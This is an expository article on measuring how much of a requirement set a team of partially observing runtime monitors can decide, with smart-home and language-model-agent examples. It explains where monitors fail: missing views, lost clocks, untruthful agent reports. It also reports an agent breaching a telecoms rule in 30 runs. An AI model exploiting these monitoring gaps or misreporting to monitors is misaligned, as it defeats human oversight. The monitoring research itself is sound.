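# Measuring how much of a requirement set a team of partially observing monitors covers

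## Requirements, monitors and partial views

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it runs. The people responsible for the system write down the conditions it must meet, which form its requirement set. A monitor, which may be a program, a person or an AI agent, observes the system and reports whether a requirement holds. Large systems usually need several monitors because each one can observe only part of what happens.

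When a team of partially observing monitors reports no violations, that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors could have detected one. If there are forty requirements and the monitors had enough information to check twelve, their reports are no evidence about the other twenty-eight, and the reports don't show that only twelve could be checked. The problem is to find how many requirements the monitors can check and to state that number without misleading readers.

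Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, encountered this problem in 456 recorded runs of a language-model agent doing customer service for a telecoms company. Several checking methods together marked 407 runs as faulty in some respect. Huang declines to call the other 49 compliant, because each method looks for one kind of failure and none would detect a failure of any other kind. Such systems may soon be common. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), expects AI agents to deal with one another much more often in shared codebases and markets, and notes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

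### Traces, views and verdicts

A trace records what held at each step of a run. In the version Bollig (2026) presents to students in *Runtime Verification*, each step is the set of facts that are true at that moment. A requirement divides traces into those that meet it and those that break it.

Under partial observation, a monitor receives a copy of the trace with some information removed. The monitor's observation map determines what is removed. Bollig gives an example with three facts, p, r and e, where e stands for an error and the observer can see only p and r. If p holds at the first step, p and e at the second, and r at the third, the observer records p, p, r, which omits the error.

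A monitor can sometimes infer a fact that its view omits. Suppose that in some system r appears after every error and never otherwise. A monitor that sees r can then infer that an error occurred, even though it didn't see the error. If the monitor instead sees p forever whether or not an error occurred, it can never tell which happened. What a monitor can infer therefore depends on both its view and the runs the system can produce.

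It also matters whether the thinned copy keeps the steps at which the monitor sees nothing. Bollig's observer still counts these steps. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AI-agent monitors whose observation maps can discard irrelevant events. If a rule requires an approval within the last six observations, such a monitor counts only the events it keeps, so it can treat an old approval as recent.

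A monitor returns a verdict based on what it has observed so far. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, a 2025 conference paper by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, starts from the usual three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace meets the requirement, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "?" (inconclusive) otherwise.

One bad step is enough to violate the requirement that a gas valve is never open while the tenants of a house are asleep. No finite number of good steps can establish that the requirement holds, because the next step may be bad. On a faultless run, even a monitor with a complete view therefore returns "?" throughout. A monitor with no information about whether the tenants are asleep also returns "?", so the two reports are identical even though only the first monitor would have caught a violation.

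### A smart home with three monitors

The gas valve comes from an example by Catta and colleagues. A company has sold Alice and Bob a smart home and installed three monitors in it, which together cover nine facts, three each with no overlap. M1 runs beside a kitchen camera and detects whether the coffee machine is making coffee (c), whether the gas valve is open (g) and whether the oven is on (o). M2 reads the motion and presence sensors, which show whether the tenants are sleeping (s), in the bathroom (b) or in the house (t). M3 runs beside a camera in the laundry area and detects whether the washing machine is running (l), whether it is empty (e) and whether it is daytime (d).

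The company gives each monitor two requirements to check. In the formulas below, G means "at every step", U means "until", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| | Requirement | Formula | Assigned to | Facts from M1 | Facts from M2 | Facts from M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The gas valve is never open while the tenants sleep | G ¬(g ∧ s) | M1 | g | s | |
| R2 | By day, the oven and the washing machine never run at the same time | G (d → ¬(l ∧ o)) | M1 | o | | d, l |
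| R3 | Whenever the tenants are awake and in the bathroom, the coffee machine makes coffee | G ((¬s ∧ b) → c) | M2 | c | s, b | |
| R4 | The tenants are at home until the washing machine runs | t U l | M2 | | t | l |
| R5 | The washing machine is not empty until it runs with the oven and the coffee machine off | ¬e U (l ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬c) | M3 | o, c | | e, l |
| R6 | By night, the washing machine never runs while the tenants sleep | G (¬d → ¬(l ∧ s)) | M3 | | s | d, l |

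Every requirement depends on facts from exactly two monitors. R1 and R3 need M1 and M2, R2 and R5 need M1 and M3, and R4 and R6 need M2 and M3.

The wording of R4 in the table follows the formula, which differs from the sentence that Catta and colleagues put beside it: if the tenants are outside the house, the washing machine will do the laundry. The formula requires the machine to run at some point and someone to be at home at every step before then. After the first wash, the formula is permanently satisfied, even if the tenants go out and leave the machine off. The sentence, on its natural reading, could still be violated. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues distinguish a property (a set of traces) from a specification (the text that describes it) and warn that a specification in English may leave the property unclear. This matters when counting requirements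 because a monitor can reach a final verdict on the formula while the sentence is still undecided.

Even if a requirement mentions facts from two monitors, one of them may be able to decide it alone by inferring what it does not see, like the observer that deduced an error from r. In the smart home, however, the state of the gas valve and the tenants' sleep are unrelated, so neither monitor can make that inference. When the valve is open, M1's view is the same whether the tenants are asleep, which breaks R1, or awake, which does not. When the tenants are asleep, M2's view is likewise the same whether the valve is open or shut.

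Sending everything to one central monitor would remove the difficulty, but Catta and colleagues object that it adds delay and network traffic and defeats the purpose of building a system from separate components. In the house, there is also no need to stream raw footage, because the kitchen camera can analyze it on the spot.

One of their traces, four steps long, shows what the division costs:

| Step | Facts that hold | M1's view | M2's view | M3's view |
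|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daytime, tenants asleep, washing machine empty | none | asleep | daytime, empty |
| 2 | Daytime, tenants in the bathroom, coffee machine on | coffee | bathroom | daytime |
| 3 | Daytime, washing machine running | none | none | daytime, running |
| 4 | Daytime, washing machine running, oven on, coffee machine on | oven, coffee | none | daytime, running |

At step 4 the oven and the washing machine run together in daylight, which breaks R2. M1 has observed the oven, and M3 has observed the daylight and the washing machine. No monitor has observed all three, so each can accurately report that it found no violation of R2.

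The opposite error can occur at step 2. The tenants are awake and in the bathroom, and the coffee machine is working, as R3 requires. M2 checks R3, but its view includes the bathroom and not the coffee machine. If M2 treats every fact outside its view as false, it reports a violation that never happened. Catta and colleagues use this case to argue for extra verdicts that mark missing information, and then test monitors that exchange observations.

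On this run, M3 can decide R5 alone, because it observes that the washing machine is empty and idle at step 1, which immediately breaks R5. If the run had begun with the machine full and running, M3 would need help, because the verdict would then depend on the oven and the coffee machine. A monitor can thus decide a requirement on some runs but not on all of them, so anyone counting the requirements that the monitors can check has to specify whether they mean on some runs or on every run.

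### Three questions behind one percentage

A claim that the monitors "cover 80 per cent of the requirements" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the monitors' views are good enough to decide 80 per cent of the requirements, that somebody has assigned a monitor to 80 per cent of them, or that an alarm follows in 80 per cent of the cases in which the system breaks a requirement. The third figure is a share of violations rather than requirements, so its denominator differs from that of the other two.

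In the smart home, the first two readings of coverage give different results. All six requirements have a monitor assigned, so counting assignments gives six out of six. But each monitor needs data from another to verify its requirements.

Whether a monitor could decide a requirement depends on the information it receives. In Ferrando's example, an agent sends reports to outside parties and a monitor has to check where they go. If somebody removes the destination from the monitor's view, perhaps for privacy, and leaves no adequate label in its place, the monitor can't decide the requirement. *AgentEval* (2026), a scheme for assessing AI agents that change the state of a system as they work, uses the term "evidence adequacy" for whether the retained evidence determines what the agent did, and treats this separately from what the agent did. A requirement that a monitor can decide may still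 not be met, and *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) makes this distinction between competence and completion.

Assignment concerns what a monitor has been instructed to do. In Ferrando's design, whoever registers a monitor lists the kinds of event it should receive, and the monitor never receives any other kind, even if the system could easily supply it. Within assignment, Huang also distinguishes a check that has been configured but not run from one that ran and found nothing. The two look the same in a summary that lists only violations.

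Huang's recordings contain real violations on which a monitor can be tested. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after a record has shown that the contract has ended, and the agent broke it in 30 runs. Huang trained a statistical monitor to predict which runs the benchmark would score as failures. It caught 161 of the 231 failures, about 70 per cent, but none of the 30 breaches. When the same kind of monitor was trained on breaches of that rule instead, it caught 22 of the 30, about 73 per cent, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that had not broken the rule. Both monitors used the same sort of event history, so the increase from 0 to 22 is due to the change of task. The totals do not show why the second monitor missed the other eight breaches. It works from weighted counts of terms in the event history, and either those counts had lost the necessary information or the monitor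 misclassified the runs despite having it.

Ferrando also distinguishes observing an action from being able to stop it. A monitor that observes a tool call only after the agent has made it can report a violation but cannot prevent it. Coverage, as used here, concerns whether monitors can report violations.

### Where the question comes from

People were checking teams of artificial agents for gaps well before language models. In the late 1990s, Lamb and Preece's *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using COVERAGE* described a tool for checking groups of knowledge-based systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. Each agent has a set of rules and, above them, a layer that describes what it can do for other agents and what it expects from them. An agent without weather information, for example, can request a forecast from another agent by sending a place and a date.

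COVERAGE searched these descriptions for commitments that the team could not meet. One agent's entry for the forecaster might differ from the forecaster's own description. The forecaster might also offer forecasts when no chain of its rules led to one, or lack a rule for some valid input. Lamb and Preece call such a failure a "breach of contract". Preece (1999), in *COVERAGE*, later published a journal article on verifying such teams.

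The tool examined the rules before anything ran. Lamb and Preece doubted that a team's running behaviour could be checked exhaustively, because the number of possible interactions is vast or infinite. They suggested making the verification system itself an agent that acts as a monitor, checking the process as it happens.

Runtime verification checks a process as it happens. The field grew up around a workshop founded in 2001. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the method gives precise information about the run under observation but has limited "execution coverage", meaning that it leaves most possible runs unexamined. This is different from the share of requirements that the monitors can decide, which hardly matters as long as one monitor sees the whole system. Catta and colleagues say that traditional runtime verification assumes such a monitor, but that this assumption rarely holds in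 distributed systems.

Amornbunchornvej brought the two concerns together in August 2026 with the verification cover, the condition that for every requirement, at least one team member can always decide it from its own view. The condition is all-or-nothing, so a team that can decide thirty-nine of forty requirements fails it, as does a team that can decide none.

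## Theory: which requirements one monitor or the whole team can decide

The verification cover depends on what it takes for one monitor to decide one requirement. Amornbunchornvej treats the situation of the system as a point x in a space, and requirement k as the set Oₖ of all points at which the requirement holds. Monitor i receives only Pᵢx, its partial view of the point. The monitor is qualified for Oₖ if any two points that look the same to it agree about the requirement:

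> For all x and y, if Pᵢx = Pᵢy, then x is in Oₖ exactly when y is in Oₖ.

Qₖ is the set of monitors that are qualified for requirement k. The verification cover holds when every Qₖ has at least one member.

One pair of look-alike situations is enough to make a monitor unqualified for a requirement. In the smart home, the kitchen monitor M1 is unqualified for R1 because it can't detect whether the tenants are asleep. How often the pair arises doesn't matter, so a monitor that could decide a requirement on 99 runs out of 100 is just as unqualified as one that could never decide it.

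### Directions that nobody sees

In Amornbunchornvej's model, each monitor has a subspace Vᵢ of a d-dimensional space, containing the directions it can represent. The monitor's view of a point is the point's projection onto Vᵢ, which keeps the part that lies in Vᵢ and drops the part at right angles to it. If monitor 1 sees only the horizontal axis of a plane, the points (1, 0) and (1, 5) both project to 1, so it can decide the requirement x = 1 but not the requirement y = 0.

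If a requirement is a single linear equation, px + qy = r, a monitor is qualified exactly when its subspace contains the direction (p, q). This is because px + qy stays constant only along lines at right angles to (p, q). The same test works in any number of dimensions.

Adding the monitors' subspaces together gives the group span S, which contains every direction that some monitor sees and every combination of such directions. Amornbunchornvej calls the directions at right angles to S the dark subspace. Suppose a requirement depends on it, so that some point x meets the requirement and x + z breaks it, where z is a shift in a dark direction. His impossibility theorem is that nobody is then qualified for this requirement. The proof is short:

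1. The shift z is at right angles to S. Every Vᵢ lies inside S, so z is at right angles to every Vᵢ.
2. Every monitor therefore projects z to zero.
3. Projection respects addition, so Pᵢ(x + z) = Pᵢx + Pᵢz = Pᵢx. Every monitor has the same view of x + z as of x.
4. One of these points meets the requirement and the other breaks it. Each monitor thus has a look-alike pair that disagrees, and Qₖ is empty.

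In this model, a team may declare its project complete only when each requirement has been checked by a qualified monitor and found met. If one Qₖ is empty, nobody can check requirement k at any point in the space, even where the goal holds. For example, suppose we add to the plane a third coordinate, height, that neither monitor sees, and add to the list a requirement that the height is 0. A team that starts at height 0 and never moves up or down always meets this requirement but can't certify it, because the monitors can't tell (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5) and couldn't see the starting height either.

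### The same condition without geometry

The argument also applies to observations that are not projections onto subspaces, such as logs and camera feeds. Huang states the condition for any observation map q, which is any rule that turns a full run z into an observation q(z). A checker that uses only the observation can be right on every run if and only if the requirement has the same truth value on any two runs that produce the same observation.

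Suppose such a checker exists. Its verdict depends only on the observation, so it is the same for all the runs in a group. If that verdict is right for each of them, the runs must agree on the requirement. Conversely, suppose the runs in every group agree. Then we can define a checker that assigns to each observation the truth value shared by all the runs that produce it.

Huang adds that the result is about whether a checker exists, not whether it can be computed. The checker in the second half of the proof is in effect a lookup table, possibly an infinite one, and a program may not be able to reproduce it. A qualified monitor therefore has enough information to decide a requirement, but may have no algorithm for doing so. For example, a monitor that sees a program's full source code and input has enough information to determine whether the program will ever stop, but Turing proved that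 no algorithm can do this in every case.

Huang's telecoms case also includes a requirement that no monitor or combination of monitors can decide. The rule against restoring a phone line whose contract has ended can refer either to what a returned record has shown or to whether the contract has actually ended. A complete log is enough to decide the first version. The second is unobservable because no source in the study reads the true state of the contract. If a record is out of date, two runs can have identical logs even though the contract had ended in only one of them.

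### Requirements that need more than one view

The converse of the impossibility theorem is false, because a requirement can depend only on things the monitors see and still leave no monitor qualified. Let monitor 1 see x and monitor 2 see y, and let the requirement be x + y = 1. Monitor 1 can't distinguish (1, 0), which meets the requirement, from (1, 1), which doesn't. Monitor 2 can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 0), which also fails the requirement. Neither monitor is qualified, but there is no dark direction because the two axes together span the plane. Anyone who receives both x and y can therefore check whether the requirement is met.

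This is a split requirement, meaning that no single monitor can decide it but their combined observations can. Huang's condition applies unchanged to the combined case if q is the list of all the monitors' observations. In the linear model, two points produce the same list exactly when their difference is dark. The combined observations therefore decide a linear equation whenever the group span contains its direction, whereas a single monitor is qualified only if its own subspace contains that direction. The direction of x + y = 1 is (1, 1), which lies on neither axis. The same is true of most directions in the plane, so qualified monitors are the exception unless whoever writes the requirements fits them to the monitors' views.

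A shared budget has the same form. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three language-model agents that may run at most 20 commands in total. If each agent sees only its own commands, no agent can decide alone whether the team is within the limit, but the team can decide by adding the three counts.

Heng also proves that agents cannot distinguish two situations with the same joint observation, however many messages they exchange, if each message depends only on the sender's own view and earlier messages. The proof shows by induction over the rounds that every message then depends only on the joint observation. If k indistinguishable situations each require a different action, random guessing can guarantee at most a 1/k chance of choosing correctly, which is one half for a pass-or-fail verdict. If agents fail to make a distinction that their joint observation does contain,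 Heng classes this as a failure of their protocol. An unobservable requirement therefore needs a new sensor or log, while a split one needs a way to combine existing observations.

One of Heng's experiments illustrates this with a language model. Three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared parameter, and the model has to work out the resulting state. When it could see the deciding last event, it solved 40 of 40 tasks. When Heng hid that event, three histories fitted the same log by design, and guessing would be right about 13 times in 40. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes produced between 12 and 17 correct answers, none significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. The experiment checks that no other clue had leaked into the prompts and measures how little extra deliberation helped, but the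 mathematical result does not depend on it.

### Individual and pooled coverage

Amornbunchornvej's definitions also allow two coverage ratios, although he proposes neither. Individual coverage is the fraction of the m listed requirements that have at least one qualified monitor, which are those with a non-empty set Qₖ. Pooled coverage is the fraction that the joint observation decides, found by applying Huang's condition to that observation.

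Pooled coverage can never be lower than individual coverage, because the joint observation includes each monitor's own view. The share of split requirements is pooled coverage minus individual coverage, and the share of unobservable requirements is 100 per cent minus pooled coverage. If four of ten requirements have a qualified monitor and the joint observation decides seven of the ten, individual coverage is 40 per cent and pooled coverage is 70 per cent. Three requirements are then split and three are unobservable.

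In the smart home of Catta and colleagues, individual coverage is 0 of 6 and pooled coverage is 6 of 6. These figures follow from their list of what each monitor sees, assuming that the nine facts can occur in any combination. Every monitor then has a look-alike pair for every requirement, meaning two histories it can't tell apart, one where the requirement holds and one where it is broken. For example, R4 requires the tenants to be at home until the washing machine runs. M2 may see them at home at the first step and out afterwards, but R4 holds if the machine starts at the second step and is broken if it never starts. M3 may see the machine start at the second step but can't tell whether anyone was at home at the first. Together, the monitors see all nine facts, so they can decide every requirement on a complete history. Any two monitors can decide two of the six requirements by pooling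 what they see, and all three are needed to decide all six.

The pooled coverage of 6 of 6 also depends on a shared clock. Suppose each monitor keeps an ordered list of what it saw and leaves out the steps at which it saw nothing. M1 reports "valve open" and M2 reports "asleep". R1 is broken if both occurred at the first step, but not if the valve was open at the first step and the tenants fell asleep at the second. The reports are the same in both cases. Each of the other five requirements has a similar pair of histories, so without the clock pooled coverage falls to 0 of 6, although the monitors still see all nine facts.

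### When somebody can always tell, but not always the same monitor

Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, study a condition called "at least one can tell", which lies between a qualified monitor and full pooling. It requires that for every behaviour the system can produce, some observer can be sure whether that behaviour was good or bad, though it may be a different observer each time. They show that the condition holds exactly when the observers can each answer yes, no or don't know in such a way that no yes or no is ever wrong and at least one observer gives a definite answer on every run.

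Suppose every parcel in a depot passes either gate A or gate B, and a camera at each gate checks the seal. Neither camera is qualified for the requirement that every parcel has a seal, because each misses the parcels that use the other gate. But each parcel passes one of the cameras, so the depot can decide the requirement from their verdicts without combining their footage.

Tripakis and Rudie also give a case in which pooling succeeds and this weaker arrangement fails. A system produces the events a and b in alternating pairs (a, b, a, b and so on), and may then add extra b's. A run is good if it has no extras. One observer sees only the a's and the other only the b's. Comparing their totals shows whether the run is good, even without a shared clock. But on the bad run abb, the first observer sees one a, as it would on the good run ab, and the second sees two b's, as it would on the good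 run abab, so neither can tell whether the run is good. Tripakis and Rudie credit a student, Martijn Goorden, with noticing the gap between the two conditions in a lecture example.

The intermediate condition, "at least one can tell", adds nothing to the count in the smart home. If no monitor is qualified for a requirement, each has at least one view that leaves the requirement open. When all combinations of views can occur, every monitor can have such a view at once, and then none can decide the requirement. For R1, this happens when the valve is open and the tenants are asleep at the same step. The condition can therefore exceed individual coverage only where the system rules out some combinations, as the depot does by sending each parcel through one gate. It still has a practical advantage over pooled observation. Tripakis and Rudie prove that an algorithm can test for it in any finite-state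 system, whereas no algorithm can test in general whether pooled observations are enough.

### Whether the team can reach the pooled verdict

Logicians have long studied this difference as a question about what a group knows. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* distinguishes "someone in the group knows" from distributed knowledge, which is what a person would know if they knew everything each member knows. If one member knows a fact and another knows that this fact implies a conclusion, the group has distributed knowledge of the conclusion even if no member knows it. Pooled coverage counts the requirements whose truth or falsity is always distributed knowledge.

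The members cannot always learn what they distributedly know by talking to each other. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) describes the belief that they can as a misconception and gives the counterexample "p is true and agent 1 does not know p". Agents 1 and 2 can have distributed knowledge of this statement, but agent 1 can never come to know it, since learning p makes the second half false. A privacy rule could create the same problem for a monitoring team. Suppose the smart home must never let the kitchen monitor find out whether the tenants are asleep. An outsider with all three records could check whether the rule had held, but sending those records to the kitchen monitor for checking would break it.

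Exchanging data doesn't change whether a requirement about a valve or a washing machine is true, but the exchange may be too limited for the monitors to decide it. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (2025) compares twelve definitions of distributed knowledge that differ in the kinds of sharing they allow. Anything a group can learn through full communication also follows from its combined information, but the reverse holds only in certain kinds of model. Pooled coverage is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what a team could decide by sharing observations, and how close a real team gets depends on its channels and protocol.

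### One goal, three counts

Both ratios count requirements, and there is usually more than one way to write a goal as a list of requirements. In Amornbunchornvej's running example, two agents must bring a system to the point (1, 0) in the plane. Agent 1 sees the horizontal coordinate, x, and agent 2 sees the vertical coordinate, y. He writes the goal as two requirements, x = 1 and y = 0. Agent 1 is qualified for the first and agent 2 for the second, so the cover holds.

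If the same goal is written as one requirement, "the system is at (1, 0)", no monitor is qualified for it. Agent 1 can't tell (1, 0) from (1, 5), and agent 2 can't tell it from (7, 0). The goal can also be written, less obviously, as the two requirements x = 1 and x + y = 1, since only (1, 0) satisfies both. Agent 1 is then qualified for the first requirement, but no monitor is qualified for the second.

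| How the list states the goal (1, 0) | Individual coverage | Pooled coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The system is at (1, 0) | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| x = 1; x + y = 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| x = 1; y = 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The agents see the same things in all three rows, yet individual coverage is 0, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on how the goal is stated. Pooled coverage is complete in all three rows, but it can also depend on how the goal is stated. If the goal also fixes a height that no agent sees, pooled coverage is 0 of 1 when the whole goal is a single requirement and 2 of 3 when each coordinate is a separate requirement.

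Some requirements can't be split into separate conditions for single monitors. For example, x + y = 1 can't be split into a condition on x and a condition on y. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet the requirement, so each condition would have to allow 1. Then (1, 1) would pass, although its sum is 2. In general, suppose each monitor's view is taken from a different situation that meets the requirement. The requirement can be split only if combining such views always gives a situation that also meets it. Tripakis and Rudie relate this test to decomposability, an older condition in the control of discrete-event systems.

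All six smart-home requirements fail the test. For example, R1 allows an open valve while the tenants are awake and a closed valve while they are asleep, but combining the open valve from the first case with the sleeping tenants from the second violates it. The score of 0 of 6 therefore does not come from lumping together conditions that the company could have listed separately.

Whether a rule looks forward or backward in time can also affect when it can be checked. Huang's rule about ended contracts has two forms that accept exactly the same completed runs. The forward form says that once a record has shown a contract to be over, the agent never restores its line. Nobody can judge this when the record arrives, because it depends on later steps. The backward form says that whenever the agent restores a line, no earlier record has shown its contract to be over. An agent that keeps the record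 in its history can check this when it acts.

None of these changes alters the goal or the rule. Replacing "the contract has ended" with "a record shows that the contract has ended" does alter the requirement, and makes an unobservable requirement decidable. As Huang notes, the two versions agree only if the records are current and available. If coverage rises after such an edit, it is because somebody weakened the requirement or made an assumption about the records. Comparing two coverage figures therefore requires knowing that they refer to the same list of requirements.

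### Assumptions behind the count

Amornbunchornvej proposes determining every Qₖ before the team does anything, in a step he calls the coverage preflight. If any Qₖ is empty, the procedure stops and reports that the team can't validly complete the task. The result depends only on the requirements and the monitors' views, so nothing the team does later changes it. No agent has to know what the others are qualified to check. Because the preflight examines the requirements one at a time, it also produces everything needed to calculate individual coverage.

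It would reject a team whose only obstacle was x + y = 1. This is right within the model, where one agent has to certify each requirement. Amornbunchornvej justifies this rule by treating the missing dimension as structure that the agent can't represent, not as information it hasn't received. The moves in his model are public, and any agent can do arithmetic on them, yet an agent still may not certify a requirement that extends beyond its subspace. That may fairly describe a plumber who is handed an electrical report, but it doesn't fit a kitchen camera that lacks one bit from a motion sensor. Pooled coverage is useful in the camera's case, but in the plumber's it may overstate what the team can do.

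The model assumes that agents report truthfully. If they don't, a non-empty Qₖ still shows that some monitor could give the right verdict, but the reported verdict may be false. If only one monitor is qualified, no other monitor can contradict it.

The subspaces are also common knowledge. Someone can write down roughly what a camera covers, but a language-model agent's context changes from step to step, so its observation map is uncertain, and a mistake about the map leads to a mistake about Qₖ. Huang lists a related limitation in which one of the checks relies on a structure that software extracts from the agent's context. If the extraction is incomplete, the check detects less without giving any sign of it.

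The model also assumes that checks are exact. If agent 1 reads x only to the nearest tenth, it cannot distinguish 1.00 from 1.04, so it is no longer qualified for x = 1, though it is still qualified for the requirement that x rounds to 1.0. The observation map can therefore include rounding, but random error is harder to accommodate because the same situation may produce different observations. Even with perfect readings, the qualification test may not be computable for arbitrary sets. Amornbunchornvej restricts his algorithms to requirements for which the test is computable, chiefly those made of linear equations and inequalities.

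The count also depends on which situations are compared. Amornbunchornvej's definition compares all points in the space, including those the system cannot reach. Tripakis and Rudie, like Bollig, compare only behaviours the system can produce. If y is always 0, monitor 1 can decide x + y = 1 after all. Restricting the comparison this way can raise both kinds of coverage, but the higher figure is only as reliable as the assumption that y stays 0. A model that excludes misbehaviour may exclude the situations that monitoring is meant to catch.

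Amornbunchornvej ran the model on random artificial teams, and success became more common as the agents' subspaces covered more of the task. He presents these runs as illustrations and calls the model "face-valid, not validated". He considers it still an empirical bet that real teams fail to certify their work for these reasons.

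## Theory: requirements that stay undecided for want of time or computation

A qualified monitor has enough information to decide its requirement from a complete history of the system. But the history is incomplete while the system runs, and working out what a history implies can be too hard for any algorithm. A requirement can therefore stay undecided even when the monitors observe every fact it mentions. Adding a sensor such as a camera would not help in that case, though it might be enough when a requirement is undecided because the monitors cannot observe the relevant facts.

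### When no finite run is long enough

A finite run can refute R1, the smart-home rule about the gas valve, but can never confirm it. A single test confirms "someone tests the alarm at least once", but no finite run can refute it. No finite run can confirm or refute "someone tests the alarm infinitely often", because any finite run may be followed by no more tests or by infinitely many.

Bollig calls a requirement monitorable for an agent if, whatever the agent has observed so far, some finite continuation would let it know whether the requirement holds. The agent knows this when the requirement holds on all the runs that fit its observations, or on none of them. An observed history is "ugly" if no finite continuation would give a verdict, and one ugly history makes a requirement unmonitorable.

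The table applies his classification to the smart home, with an alarm test (a) added. F means "at some step" and X means "at the next step". The table assumes that the monitor sees everything and that any sequence of facts can occur.

| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gas valve is never open while the tenants sleep | G ¬(g ∧ s) | No | Yes | Yes |
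| Someone tests the alarm at least once | F a | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tenants are at home until the washing machine runs | t U l | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tests the alarm at least once, or the tenants are always at home | F a ∨ G t | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone tests the alarm at the second step, or infinitely often | X a ∨ G F a | Yes | No | No |
| Someone tests the alarm infinitely often | G F a | No | No | No |

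Monitorability only rules out histories after which no further observation could produce a verdict, so a monitorable requirement can still stay undecided. R1 is monitorable, but on a faultless run its monitor returns "?" forever.

Monitorability also differs from having a qualified monitor. A monitor that sees every alarm test is qualified for "infinitely often", because a complete infinite history shows whether the requirement holds, yet the requirement is unmonitorable. Conversely, if some errors set off a siren and others leave no visible sign, "no error ever occurs" is monitorable for a monitor that sees only the siren, because the siren may still sound at any time and reveal a violation. The monitor is nevertheless unqualified, because a run with a silent error looks the same to it as a run with no error. High individual coverage therefore does not guarantee that verdicts will arrive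 while the system runs.

Bollig proves that an algorithm can test whether a requirement is monitorable if the system has finitely many states and the requirement is a temporal-logic formula like those in the table, even when the agent sees only some of the facts. The algorithm builds one finite machine that recognises the observations from which the agent knows the requirement holds, and a second that recognises those from which it knows the requirement fails. It runs both alongside a third that recognises the observations the system can produce. Together the machines form a finite graph, and the requirement is monitorable if every reachable point has a path to a verdict.

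This result depends on time passing in discrete steps. If a requirement is given as a timed automaton, a finite machine with real-valued clocks, no algorithm can always determine whether it is monitorable, even for an observer who sees everything. Bollig also describes a type of timed requirement that is always monitorable for such an observer. It requires some condition on the past to hold at every step, as in "Whenever the valve opens, the tenants have been awake for at least ten minutes."

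A monitor may be guaranteed to reach a verdict without any limit on how long it takes. In one of Bollig's systems, every invisible error eventually leads to a visible signal that lets the monitor detect it, but any number of steps may pass first. Waiting longer helps in this case, but not with a requirement such as "someone tests the alarm infinitely often". That requirement needs rewriting, for example as "someone tests the alarm at least once every 30 days", which is violated by a single 30-day gap without a test. The new version is stricter, because the original also allows tests at ever longer intervals.

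### Monitors that give up

Runtime verification usually avoids unmonitorable requirements, because a monitor for one may run forever without reaching a verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) keeps such requirements and adds a fourth verdict, "give up". A monitor returns "?" only while some finite continuation could still lead to "true" or "false". Once none can, it returns "give up", which frees its memory and computing time for other work.

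Their example is a simulated rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. One requirement is that it inspects tank 1 infinitely often. The monitor stops without a verdict before the rover has moved, so partial monitoring gains nothing.

A second requirement is that radiation readings stay low until the rover encounters high or medium radiation. After a high reading, the rover must eventually head for decontamination. After a medium reading, it must inspect tanks infinitely often. The monitor returns "?" while readings are low. After a high reading, it keeps returning "?" until the rover receives the command to go to decontamination, and then returns "true". After a medium reading, it gives up. If any other event occurs before a high or medium reading, it returns "false". The usual policy would discard the whole requirement, including the part about high radiation, which a monitor can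 check.

Ferrando and Cardoso build such a monitor from an ordinary one, represented as a finite-state machine. For each state labelled "?", their program checks whether a state labelled "true" or "false" can be reached from it, and changes the label to "give up" if none can. This takes time polynomial in the size of the machine. The machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but they point out that formulas are usually short.

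The method works on the finished machine, so it also applies to Bollig's monitors with partial views. "Give up" can then result from a lack of time or from the partial view. The partial view is the cause, for example, when an error never has any visible effect. A monitor for "no error ever occurs" then gives up at the start, but a sensor for the error would make the requirement monitorable. If the monitor still gives up when the analysis is repeated with a full view, the cause is a lack of time; otherwise, it is the partial view.

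### Observing the system more than once

Some requirements concern what a system can do, but a single run shows only one thing it could have done. In *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification*, Achilleos and Kyriakou (2026) determine what several runs from the same starting state can establish. In their framework, finite observations can verify a property exactly when every system with the property can produce a finite observation that no system without it could produce.

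Suppose a house controller must be able, from standby, either to test the alarm or to shut the gas valve. One run can show only one of these as its first action, but two runs can show both. More runs can help confirm that something is possible, but they can't confirm that something is impossible, because a system with a behaviour not yet seen could have produced the same runs.

Runs also don't show when a system made a choice. One controller starts its night routine and can then either lock the doors or dim the lights. Another chooses between the two before it starts the routine. Both can produce the same runs, so no collection of logs can distinguish them. Achilleos and Kyriakou prove that monitors can verify strictly more properties when their observations also record the options available at each point. If the observations record missing options too, monitors can even confirm that a system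 has stopped and can do nothing further. Getting such observations would probably require access beyond ordinary logging, such as a way to restore the system to an earlier state and try another action.

### What a group of agents can force

The remaining obstacles concern computation. In alternating-time temporal logic, a requirement can state that a coalition of agents has a strategy for reaching a goal whatever the other agents do. For example, it can state that the agents controlling the valve and the oven can together prevent a gas leak. Even a monitor that sees every fact in a run observes only what happened, which may differ from what the coalition could have forced.

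One can instead check the requirement against a model of the system before anything runs. Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the known result that this problem is undecidable for agents with both imperfect information and perfect recall. Such agents cannot distinguish some states, and their strategies may depend on everything they have observed. Undecidability means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula, although many individual cases may be solvable.

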